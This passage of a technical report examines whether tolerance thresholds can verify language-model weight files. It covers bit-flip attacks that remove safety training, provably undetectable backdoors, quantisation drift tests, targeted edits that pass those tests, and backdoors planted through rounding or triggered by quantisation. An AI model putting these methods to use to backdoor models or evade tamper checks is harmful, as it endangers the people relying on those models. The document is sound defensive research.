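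Other files share the approved SHA-256 digest, but finding one is infeasible. Harmful weights are much easier to find because an attacker can use the same calculation that developers use in training, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the network's output. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that finding 25 damaging bit changes in a model with 7 billion weights takes about nine days on one graphics card.

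The engineer can't justify a threshold by testing random changes alone, because the attacker has no reason to pick a typical change. If she changed the approved weights at random a thousand times, always staying within ε, and the model worked every time, she would learn only how typical changes affect it.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured the effects of random and worst-case changes to the weights of three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. Random noise left the scores almost unchanged up to a certain level, beyond which the models lost their abilities. They then searched for the worst direction in which to move the weights, keeping the total amount of change the same. In that direction, the scores collapsed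 at the smallest step tested.

Tests on one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, showed with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave its safety score intact at a given noise level. That is good evidence about random noise, but an attacker needs only one of the remaining directions. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples produced a direction in which the model's safety score fell quickly while its other scores held up, so testing only its general abilities would not have revealed the change.

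### A small example

A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. In the last layer, a hidden vector h represents the text so far, and each token has its own list of weights. The token's score is the inner product of the two:

s = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ.

Suppose h has 1,500 coordinates with an average magnitude of 1. An attacker raises a token's weight by 0.002 wherever h is positive and lowers it by 0.002 wherever h is negative. Every product in the sum then rises by 0.002 × |hᵢ|, so the score rises by

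0.002 × (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h₁₅₀₀|) = 0.002 × 1,500 = 3.

The model gives each token a probability proportional to eˢ, where s is the token's score. Adding 3 to one score multiplies that token's odds by e³, or about 20. A token that had a 5 per cent chance of coming next now has a 51 per cent chance, although no weight has changed by more than 0.002.

If the engineer instead moved each weight up or down by 0.002 at random, most of the resulting increases and decreases in the score would cancel. If every coordinate of h has magnitude 1, the score would typically shift by 0.002 × √1,500, or about 0.08. The chance of reaching even half of the attacker's shift is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰, so the engineer could not feasibly run enough random trials to discover the danger.

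The same cancellation helps to hide the attacker's edit, because on a text whose hidden vector is unrelated to h, the token's score also shifts by only about 0.08. Hidden vectors in real models tend to be somewhat similar to one another, so the edit would probably affect other texts more than this, but its effect would still be strongest on texts like the one the attacker chose.

The gap between the attacker's shift and a random shift is wider in larger models, because the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of coordinates and the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. With 4,096 coordinates, the attacker could add 8.2 to the score, while random changes would typically move it by 0.13.

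### Why worst-case limits become too loose

In this example, the largest possible shift is easy to calculate. It is ε times the sum of the magnitudes in h. A verifier who could calculate such a limit for a whole model could choose ε to keep every output safe.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive a limit of this kind for one input at a time. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the runner-up. Let L be the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights change. A change to the weights can alter the model's answer only if

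γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖w − w′‖₂,

where ‖w − w′‖₂ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Any smaller change is safe for that input.

They applied this to ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, which they had trained with a dormant backdoor that pruning would activate. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, which gives a safe distance of 0.0032, or about a millionth per weight if the change is spread evenly over the network. In the experiment, the answer changed when pruning had moved the weights by 0.091, nearly 30 times the safe distance.

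Even the lower figure isn't a full guarantee, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from the network's sensitivity at its current weights, and the network could be more sensitive at other weights within that distance. Other images also have their own margins and values of L.

A true upper limit on L is hard to obtain for a deep network. A change in one layer alters the numbers passed to the next, and each later layer may amplify the difference. The usual method multiplies together the greatest possible amplification in each layer. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) tracks worst-case errors through the layers this way.

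Multiplying these maxima can overestimate the total amplification, because different layers may amplify different things. For example, suppose a network passes along two numbers. Odd-numbered layers double the first and halve the second, and even-numbered layers do the reverse. After 32 layers both numbers return to their original values, so the network amplifies nothing. But each layer's maximum amplification is 2, so the calculated limit is 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

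For this simple network, a verifier could combine all the layers first and find that they cancel. Evans and Tanner combined the layers first in a ten-layer network of the same linear type, and their limit followed the measured results fairly closely. Practical networks have nonlinear steps between layers, whose effect depends on the input, so a verifier can't combine the layers once for all inputs.

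Recent work has improved such limits mainly by building networks differently. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes training small language models with a cap on how much they can amplify changes. The calculated cap still rose rapidly with depth unless the size of the weights was strictly limited. The models' largest internal values were much smaller than the high caps would suggest, at only 50 to 110, compared with 148,000 in an ordinary model.

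*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended guarantees to image classifiers with 1 to 2 billion weights. The classifiers' layers are designed so that a difference between two images can't grow as it passes through them. The guarantees cover changes to the image, not to the weights, and nobody can add them to an existing language model that lacks this design.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail on a real computer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified program that certifies whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. He added very large constants to a digit classifier. These would cancel in exact arithmetic, but they magnified the classifier's rounding errors about a million times. The classifier remained 98.33 per cent accurate, and the program still certified 9,549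 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Constants that large would fail most distance checks, but they show that an adversary who controls the weights can undermine a proof that ignores rounding. Murray also presents a method that accounts for rounding, but it too covers changes to the input rather than the weights.

Chen and colleagues do offer a guarantee about weights, for a model that adds fresh random noise to them before use. Let σ be the size of the noise in each weight and p the noisy model's average score on a test. After any change of Euclidean length r, the noisy model's average score is at least

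Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on a test of harmful requests, σ was 0.003 and p at least 0.9. A change of length 0.003 could therefore reduce the guaranteed score to 0.61. The edit to one token's weights in the earlier example has a length of 0.077, for which the guaranteed score is effectively zero.

The noise has a length of about 260 across the model's 7.6 billion weights, and the model tolerates it well. The guarantee holds only over such short distances because it has to cover the worst direction. It also applies only to the average score, which a backdoor triggered by one particular request could leave almost unchanged.

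### Language models altered by a few bits

A model may tolerate much larger weight changes than a proof can guarantee are safe. But in language models, researchers have found harmful changes that are very small by several measures.

Coalson and colleagues tested ten open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. In each model they flipped between 5 and 25 bits, each in a different weight. They then put 159 harmful requests to the model, used a separate classifier to judge the answers, and measured the model's accuracy on a set of ordinary tasks. Five of the models and the average for all ten are shown here:

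| Model | Bits flipped | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 5 | 12.0% | 94.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 25 | 9.4% | 80.5% | −4.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25 | 1.3% | 86.8% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 6.3% | 86.8% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 | 8.2% | 98.1% | −2.6 |
| Average of ten | 18 | 9.1% | 89.6% | −2.3 |

Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Models with more extensive safety training generally needed more flips, but never more than 25. Because the altered model loses little accuracy, an engineer who ran ordinary tests on it would probably accept it.

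The study was mainly about attacks on models already in memory. The researchers altered five models on a real graphics card by disturbing the memory cells that held them. A digest check on the file would not detect this, because the file stays the same. But an attacker who can edit the file could make the same changes there, and a check that tolerates a few hundred changed bits would accept them.

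*SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit pushed the accuracy of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models below random guessing on two standard tests. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a scan for unusually large weights would miss it. Users would soon notice the damage, so this attack is better suited to sabotage than to a hidden backdoor.

The effect of flipping a single bit depends heavily on which bit is flipped. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found that the effect varied with the method used to select the bit. Some flips made a model tend to repeat the same string whatever the input. They also flipped bits at the same positions in image-and-text models built on the same language models, and the effects varied there too.

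Some models also depend heavily on a few weights, which researchers call super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that setting them to zero severely damages two versions of the OLMo model. But zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though Qwen's were larger than those in the smaller OLMo model. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Qwen and Gemma may still have critical weights, since the test covered only their largest ones.

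A verifier may be able to rule out such attacks in some cases. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) presents a program that treats the altered weights as unknowns and calculates what outputs could result. The program is meant to either prove that no bit-flip attack exists or identify every vulnerable weight. Such a proof would support a threshold, because it covers the whole accepted set. But no sound program could prove that 25 flips are harmless in the models Coalson and colleagues altered, because harmful flips exist in those models.

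### Backdoors that inspection can't find

An engineer who accepts files within a threshold can't always find backdoors by inspecting the files afterwards. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings inspection can't detect a backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that performs well, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

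Their first construction works for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist and the bank can only query the model. The company adds a component that checks the application for a hidden valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree, so any test the bank has the computing power to run will give the same result on both. Someone who examined the model's internals might still notice the added component.

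The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can tell the result from an honestly trained model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The version for a method called random Fourier features relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, and the version for a simple type of neural network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

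Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that these white-box results apply only to networks with one hidden layer. In the lattice-based version, someone without the key can outperform the backdoor's owner at finding inputs that fool the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to deeper networks, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The owner of the backdoor can then turn any input into a different one that the model treats as almost the same. Honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which kind a model is. Earlier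 work they cite covers some language models, but uses cryptography that is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit in the other direction for attackers who plant a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those labels, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. This doesn't help the engineer much, because she would first need examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

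The results mean that neither clean test results nor a search through the weights is a general substitute for an exact reference. They don't show that every threshold admits an undetectable backdoor, because none of the theorems concerns a model that must stay within a set distance of a particular reference. An authentic digest would reveal any tampering after approval without anyone having to inspect the model, but it would not reveal a backdoor that the trainer planted earlier.

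### Accidental damage

A distance test makes more sense when nobody chooses the changes. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model stored with eight-bit weights. On average, about one bit in 3,300 flipped, or roughly 200,000 bits if all of the model's main weight tables were included. The model performed close to normally in most of the 500 trials.

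The model failed badly in 26 trials, or 5.2 per cent. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, exceeded 100 in these trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers traced such failures to single bits that could each cause the damage alone.

An operator could use trials like these to set a tolerance for faulty memory, because memory faults aren't aimed at the critical bits. She would need to run the trials on her own model at a realistic error rate. If one failure in twenty was too many, she could lower the tolerance and repeat them.

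The tolerance doesn't help her much with a damaged file, though, since she can download it again. It is more useful for a model already in service, where the choice is between interrupting users to reload it and continuing to run it with a few bad bits.

### Smaller thresholds and other measures

Reducing ε reduces how far an attacker can shift a token's score. In the example with 1,500 coordinates, lowering ε from 0.002 to 0.0002 would reduce the largest shift from 3 to 0.3. But a model's top two tokens often have nearly equal scores. If they differ by 0.03, ε must be below 0.00002 to keep the second token from overtaking the first, and lower still if the attacker can also change the first token's weights.

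A limit of 0.00002 would make the check nearly exact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so under this limit it could not change at all. Smaller weights could still change a little. The limit also accounts for only one layer, but an attacker could spread changes over all of them.

The guarantee from Chen and colleagues leads to a similar result. In their example, the guaranteed score stays above 0.8 only if the total change is shorter than about 0.0013. Moving a single weight of 0.2 to the next value that bfloat16 can store is already a change of 0.001. A threshold this strict would reject nearly all the legitimate changes it was meant to allow, including quantisation, whose rounding errors are large enough to hide a targeted edit.

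An attacker who helped train the approved model can also arrange for a harmful model to have nearly the same weights. Evans and Tanner trained the image classifier VGG16 so that simplifying its last layer would activate a backdoor. The simplification raised the share of marked images that produced the attacker's chosen answer from 10.1 to 96.2 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

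The choice of distance measure mostly determines whether an attacker prefers a few large edits, which barely affect the number of changed weights or the average change, or many tiny edits, which barely affect the maximum change. Coalson and colleagues give an example where flipping one bit changes a weight from −0.109 to −7,168. In a model with 8 billion weights, this adds less than a millionth to the average change.

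A verifier could limit both the number of altered weights and the size of each change. This is the strongest of these options and would stop many known bit-flip attacks. But the verifier would still need evidence that no harmful edit fits within both limits, and an honestly quantised copy would fail the check because quantisation changes nearly every weight.

She could also count changes more heavily if they affect the model's answers more. But she would have to choose the inputs on which to measure the effect, and an attacker could build a backdoor triggered by an input she didn't choose.

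## Telling conversion differences from tampering in quantised models

An honestly quantised copy is too far from the original weights to pass a strict distance check. A verifier can instead quantise the approved weights herself and measure how far her file is from the one she downloaded. Two honest conversions of the same weights should be nearly identical, so a small tolerance might allow for the differences between them and still expose tampering.

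Quantised models are the strongest practical case for approximate matching, because many people run quantised files that the provider's signature doesn't cover. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counts over 70,000 shared models in the most popular family of quantised formats, and more than 100 million downloads. A tolerance would help these models' users only if honest conversions differ less from the reference than harmful edits do.

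### How a GGUF file stores its weights

The open-source program llama.cpp converts models to GGUF and runs them. Its most popular formats, called k-quants, use two to six bits for most weights. In Q4_K_M, for example, most of the model's tables of weights use four bits and some use more.

In the four-bit format, the program divides each group of 256 weights into eight blocks of 32. It chooses a scale s and a minimum m for each block, and gives each weight a whole-number code q from 0 to 15. When the model runs, the software restores each weight as s × q + m.

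Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.30 to 0.45. With a minimum m = −0.30 and a step size s = 0.05, the 16 codes cover that range evenly. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.4 steps above the minimum, so its code is 8, and the software restores it as 0.10.

Spreading the codes evenly is simple but rarely gives the smallest error. The program therefore searches for the s and m that minimise

Σ uᵢ (xᵢ − (s qᵢ + m))²,

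where xᵢ is an original weight and uᵢ is its importance. It changes the scale slightly, works out the codes that the new scale would give, and calculates the best s and m for those codes. It keeps the result if the error has fallen, then tries another scale. After the search, it rounds the scales and minima themselves to save space, and computes the codes one last time from the rounded values.

The program can estimate a weight's importance from its size. It can also read an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text.

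### Why honest conversions differ

Two machines can compute different scales if they round at different points in the calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it fuses the two operations, it rounds only after subtracting and gets 0.0088.

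Suppose these are two calculations of the error for one candidate scale, and a rival scale has an error of 0.0095. The computer that rounds twice will choose the rival, while the computer that fuses will choose the first scale.

The choice of scale affects some weights far more than others. In a block with a minimum of 0, changing the scale from 0.1000 to 0.1002 moves a weight that keeps code 3 only from 0.3000 to 0.3006. But an original weight of 0.3503 is 3.503 steps on the old scale, which rounds to 4, and 3.496 steps on the new one, which rounds to 3. Its restored value falls from 0.4000 to 0.3006. Conversion differences therefore consist of many tiny shifts and a few jumps of about a whole step.

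The compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, decides whether to fuse. Version 14 of Apple's compiler began fusing by default, according to 3GPP's *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*, a code change from the body that sets mobile-phone standards. The project's output was no longer bit-exact, and the developers fixed this by switching fusing off.

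Fusing also explains why Liu and Tsai got different files when they quantised the same 16-bit model, with 1.5 billion weights, on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor. Repeating the conversion on the same machine always produced an identical file. Between the machines, only one of the four formats matched, an eight-bit one that doesn't use a scale search. When they compiled the program with fusing switched off, all four matched.

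The differences were in the weights, not in the descriptive data at the start of the file. About 0.12 per cent of the bytes that store scales differed, as did about 0.034 per cent of the bytes that store codes. Well over 99.9 per cent of the file therefore matched, much as in the engineer's file. Liu and Tsai found that the share of differing bytes grew with model size, from 1.5 billion weights to 7 and 14 billion.

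### What publishers record

A verifier who knows how a publisher built a file can repeat the build and check that the digests match exactly. Liu and Tsai checked how often publishers provide the information needed to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no weight file, leaving 198 from 61 publishers.

Liu and Tsai's protocol required the source weights, any importance matrix, the version of the conversion program, and a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor. None of the 198 repositories provided all of this. GGUF has no standard field for the program version or the build environment, so no file could have met the requirements through its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for users. Nineteen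 cards named the release of llama.cpp, but none named the compiler, the processor type or the fusing setting used for the conversion.

The result describes what publishers disclose, not whether anyone can reproduce their files. The source weights and any importance matrix were publicly available for 148 of the repositories. That count may be too high, because for a fine-tuned model it may include cases where only the parent model's weights were available. The count fell to 111 when the repository itself had to include a full-precision GGUF file. The build environment may also not matter for 44 of the files examined, because Liu and Tsai had not shown that it has an effect for the formats those files used.

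A verifier can also guess the missing settings. If her digest then matches the published one, this is as conclusive as if the publisher had recorded the settings. If it doesn't match, she can't tell whether she guessed wrong or the publisher tampered with the file.

### Rebuilding published files

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository included its own full-precision file, its importance matrix, and a card listing the llama.cpp release. They compared digests of each table of weights and ignored the metadata, where llama.cpp records file paths from the computer it runs on.

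The information on the card was enough to rebuild only one of the eight files. The label "Q4_K_M" didn't fully determine the format of each table, because the publisher had kept some tables at higher precision than the standard recipe does. The verifier can copy these formats from the finished file. The fusing setting was also missing from the card, and it was not recorded anywhere else.

With both supplied, and fusing switched off on the Arm machine, the results were:

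| Model | Format | Rebuilt from the card alone | Rebuilt on x86 | Rebuilt on Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 4-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 4-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4-bit | No | No | No |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8-bit | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 8-bit | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

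The two eight-bit failures on Arm were harmless, because one table in each file contained blocks of zeros, which the two processors stored as different codes that both restore to zero. The four-bit file for the 7B model is a harder case. The older release of llama.cpp used for it adapts the conversion code to the exact processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched only 170 of the 339 tables.

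The same problem occurred with another model converted by that release. Four honest rebuilds produced three different outputs, none of which matched the published file. Nothing suggests that the publisher tampered with the file, but a verifier who had only these rebuilds couldn't rule it out.

The method worked on a model from another provider, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. After copying the table formats, Liu and Tsai rebuilt its four-bit and eight-bit files exactly on x86. They also rebuilt all 23 formats the publisher offers for the smallest Qwen3.5 model.

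They could not recreate the importance matrix, though. They recomputed all 186 of its entries from the sample text linked from the card, and none was identical to the published one. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, but quantising with the recomputed matrix still changed 141 of 335 tables. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's copy. Rebuilding with that copy shows that the publisher used it, but doesn't show whether whoever made it had honest intentions.

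### Measuring honest drift against edits

If the verifier can't reproduce the publisher's settings, she can still check whether the differences look like rounding. Liu and Tsai tested this by restoring the weights from two files and taking the difference Δw for each weight. They divided Δw by σ, the standard deviation of the weights in the same table, to make results from different tables comparable.

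For the four-bit version of the 1.5-billion-weight model, fusing changed 0.22 per cent of the weights. The median change was 0.014σ, and 99 per cent of the changes were no larger than 0.26σ. Liu and Tsai then simulated a dishonest converter who moves randomly chosen codes up or down by one. This produced a median change of about 0.27σ, roughly 20 times the median from fusing.

An attacker can't make each weight's change smaller by editing fewer weights, because the smallest change to a code moves its weight by a whole step. Liu and Tsai therefore measured the share of weights in each table that differed by more than 0.1σ, which they call the tail fraction. Tiny shifts in scale don't count towards it, but most one-step edits to four-bit codes do.

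They defined the detection floor as the smallest share of edited weights at which the tail fraction reliably separates altered tables from honest ones. "Reliably" meant that, if someone picked an altered table and an honest one at random, the altered one would have the higher tail fraction at least 99 per cent of the time. These were the floors for a verifier who knows the release and faces only the difference in fusing:

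| Format | Median one-step edit | Weights with honest drift above 0.1σ | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K (4-bit) | 0.27σ | 0.018% | 0.02% |
| Q5_K (5-bit) | 0.13σ | at most 0.002% | 0.005% |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 0.06σ | at most 0.002% | 0.05% |
| IQ4_XS (4-bit) | not given | at most 0.002% | 0.005% |

The six-bit format has the highest floor, even though it drifts very little, because its steps are so fine that most one-step edits fall below 0.1σ and aren't counted.

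Slightly above these floors, the test detected every altered table at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That rate applies to each table, and the model has nearly 200 of them, so an untampered model would set off about two false alarms. A verifier who has to accept or refuse a whole model therefore needs a different rule.

### Two million edits within the tolerance

Liu and Tsai also tested a rule that pools all the tables and sets one limit for the model. The limit must allow for every honest build the verifier might meet, and some differ much more than others. Between the two Arm builds, 0.018 per cent of four-bit weights drifted by more than 0.1σ. When the program used instructions specific to the x86 machine, the figure was 0.13 to 0.19 per cent.

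A verifier who doesn't know which build the publisher used has to set a limit that allows for the noisiest one. Liu and Tsai set the limit at 0.19 per cent, the largest value they found among five pairs of untampered builds. With that limit, the test flagged every model in which at least 0.2 per cent of the weights had been edited at random, and it passed the one untampered published file they had kept aside.

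An attacker whose own build drifts by only 0.018 per cent can use the rest of the allowance for edits. The four-bit tables contain 1.1 billion weights, and 0.17 per cent of those is about 1.9 million, so Liu and Tsai estimate that around two million one-step edits could go undetected. If the verifier knows which pair of builds she is comparing, the number falls to about 200,000.

Even the lower number is large compared with the 5 to 25 flipped bits that were enough to remove the safety training from other language models. But those flips could change a weight enormously, and Liu and Tsai test for large edits separately, using the greatest value of |Δw|/σ in the model. Honest builds reached at most 2.36, while moving a single code as far as it would go gave between 2.40 and 2.52.

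The gap between 2.36 and 2.40 is very narrow for a rule meant to separate untampered files from tampered ones. The highest value for an untampered file comes from a handful of builds of one model, and another untampered build could easily exceed it. An attacker can also stay just within the limit, since both tests are public and the attacker can run them before uploading the file.

### Edits chosen to pass the tests

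The two million edits were placed at random, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by choosing edits carefully. Liu and Tsai tried three ways of choosing them.

The first experiment multiplied the scales throughout the four-bit tables by a constant, which moves every weight by less than one quantisation step. An increase of 0.5 per cent passed all the tests and raised the model's perplexity by 0.29 per cent, a barely noticeable loss of quality. An increase of 2 per cent ruined the model, but it was detected because the tail fraction rose to 1.3 per cent. The tests seem to catch this kind of tampering before it does much harm.

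They then edited only the weights with the smallest steps. About 4.7 million weights, or 0.43 per cent of the total, have steps below 0.1σ, and an attacker could change all of them without detection. These edits are weak because each change is small. Together they alter the weights by an eighth to a quarter as much as the same number of random edits.

The edits in the third experiment were just as small, but Liu and Tsai aimed them at a particular answer. Their method resembles the earlier example, in which nudging each of a token's weights in the most useful direction raised its score. Qwen2.5-1.5B stores these weights in a six-bit table, where a single step is below 0.1σ for 95.5 per cent of the entries. By changing only those entries, Liu and Tsai could raise a token's score by about 4, which multiplies its odds by around 55.

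They tried this on three prompts. After "the opposite of hot is", the altered model's top choice for the next word was "hot". On a factual question, they made the model choose a word it had originally ranked tenth. On "two plus two equals", the answer didn't change, although they had calculated that it would. The edits passed every test in all three cases, because no weight had moved by more than 0.1σ.

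This is a small demonstration, which Liu and Tsai describe as a diagnostic rather than a usable backdoor. They ran the altered table in a full-precision copy of the model and changed only single words. But one successful case is enough to show that the tests are not sound.

Tighter limits would not solve the problem. Untampered builds differ from the reference by a whole quantisation step where a weight lies close to a rounding boundary, so a verifier who rejected all such differences would reject untampered files.

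Comparing the files this way also saves the verifier very little work, because the tolerance only removes the need to find the right build settings. To measure the drift, she still needs the source weights and the importance matrix, and she has to run the conversion herself. She then has a quantised file made from the approved weights, and she could load that file instead.

The detection experiments used two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and four k-quant or similar formats. The rebuilding experiments added larger Qwen models and one Granite model. All the experiments, reported in an October 2026 preprint, used llama.cpp on CPUs. Other common methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run on GPUs, where honest results may vary more. Other formats or models could also have higher or lower floors. The targeted edit is less likely to depend on these details, since it needs only fine steps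 and a token whose score is close to the top.

### Error limits in a proposed standard

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard, proposes that whoever quantises a model should sign a record of the conversion. The record contains exact digests of the original weights, the quantised file and the conversion program. It also gives the largest error and the mean squared error in each layer, measured against the original weights. Verifiers can check whether these errors are acceptable, and an unusually high error in one layer may point to tampering.

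The exact digests and the signature already expose any change made after the record was signed. The error limits therefore matter only if the converter is dishonest. Such a converter could write false numbers in the record, and a verifier would need the original weights to detect them.

Accurate error figures wouldn't help much either, because quantisation itself causes large errors. Rounding a weight to the nearest code can change it by up to half a step, and the step size, set by the block's scale, varies from block to block. If the largest scale in a layer is 0.02, correct rounding can produce errors of up to 0.01. A converter could then round every weight in a block with a scale of 0.008 to the wrong neighbour, and no error in that block would exceed 0.008.

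The mean squared error is no more revealing. It is s²/12, or about 0.083s², when rounding errors are spread evenly. Rounding a weight that lies 3.45 steps above the minimum to 4 instead of 3 increases its squared error from 0.2025s² to 0.3025s². If a converter did this to one weight in a thousand, the layer's mean squared error would rise by only 0.12 per cent.

The draft recommends that software set maximum errors for each quantisation method and refuse models that exceed them, but it suggests no values. Its example record can't be correct, because it gives one layer a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. A mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which here is 0.00000144.

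These details come from the March 2026 version. Version 01 followed on 26 August. Liu and Tsai report that it records the same three digests, along with error tolerances for each layer, but doesn't require the importance matrix. The digest of the conversion program identifies the program, but someone with a different computer couldn't use it to build an equivalent one. One person submitted the proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

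### Backdoors added during conversion

A converter can do much more harm by rounding than the error figures suggest. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack, QURA, that plants backdoors by controlling only whether weights are rounded up or down. The attack assumes that the attacker has tampered with the quantisation software or runs a conversion service.

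They tested it on three image classifiers and on BERT, an older language model used here to classify text. These are some of the results, with accuracy measured on ordinary inputs and attack success on inputs that contained the trigger:

| Model and task | Accuracy after ordinary 4-bit quantisation | Accuracy with backdoor, 4-bit | Attack success, 4-bit | Attack success, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
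| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 63.2% | 100% | 83.6% |
| ViT, Tiny-ImageNet | 67.5% | 73.2% | 99.96% | 98.1% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 85.3% | 84.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| BERT, IMDb | 90.8% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 70.6% |

At four bits, the backdoor usually worked and reduced accuracy only slightly. The backdoored ViT was more accurate than the ordinary quantised version, so a buyer who compared the two on a standard test would have chosen the backdoored one. Results were uneven at eight bits, where rounding changes the weights less. ResNet-18 reached 95 per cent attack success on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, but its accuracy fell from 53 to 20 per cent, which any user would notice.

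The models are much smaller than current language models. The experiments also didn't use GGUF files or Liu and Tsai's tests, which might catch an attack that changes the rounding of so many weights. But the results weaken the argument that rounding differences are harmless because they are small.

An exact rebuild would expose this attack, provided the verifier's own software is clean. If she installed the same tampered program as the converter, she could reproduce the backdoor and take the matching digest as proof that the file has not been tampered with.

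### Backdoors prepared before conversion

An attacker can also leave the conversion to someone honest. In Egashira and colleagues' attack, he publishes a full-precision model that behaves well and turns malicious when anyone quantises it. They tested three language models and nine k-quant formats. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results with the Q4_K_M format were:

| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Attacker's model, full precision | Attacker's model, quantised |
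|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code has no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answer mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Model refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

In full precision, the attacker's model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to a security team. One prepared model could also work against all nine formats, so the attacker didn't need to know which one users would choose. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt to repeat the attack on a model with half a billion weights failed, so the attack may be harder to carry out than the published results suggest.

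An exact rebuild can't detect this attack. The converter applies the standard program to the signed weights, and anyone who repeats the conversion with the same settings gets the same malicious file. Every digest matches because nobody has tampered with anything since the provider signed the model. Allowing a tolerance doesn't help, because the file is identical to the verifier's own.

Sharif's draft lists this kind of attack among the threats it addresses and cites a success rate of 88.7 per cent, the headline figure in *Mind the Gap*. But the errors in the quantised file come from an honest conversion, so limits loose enough to accept honest conversions would normally accept the attacked file too.

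Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantisation could restore the original level of code security, but the amount needed differed between models. Noise of about 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 0.001 noticeably reduced its quality. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights needed about 0.001.

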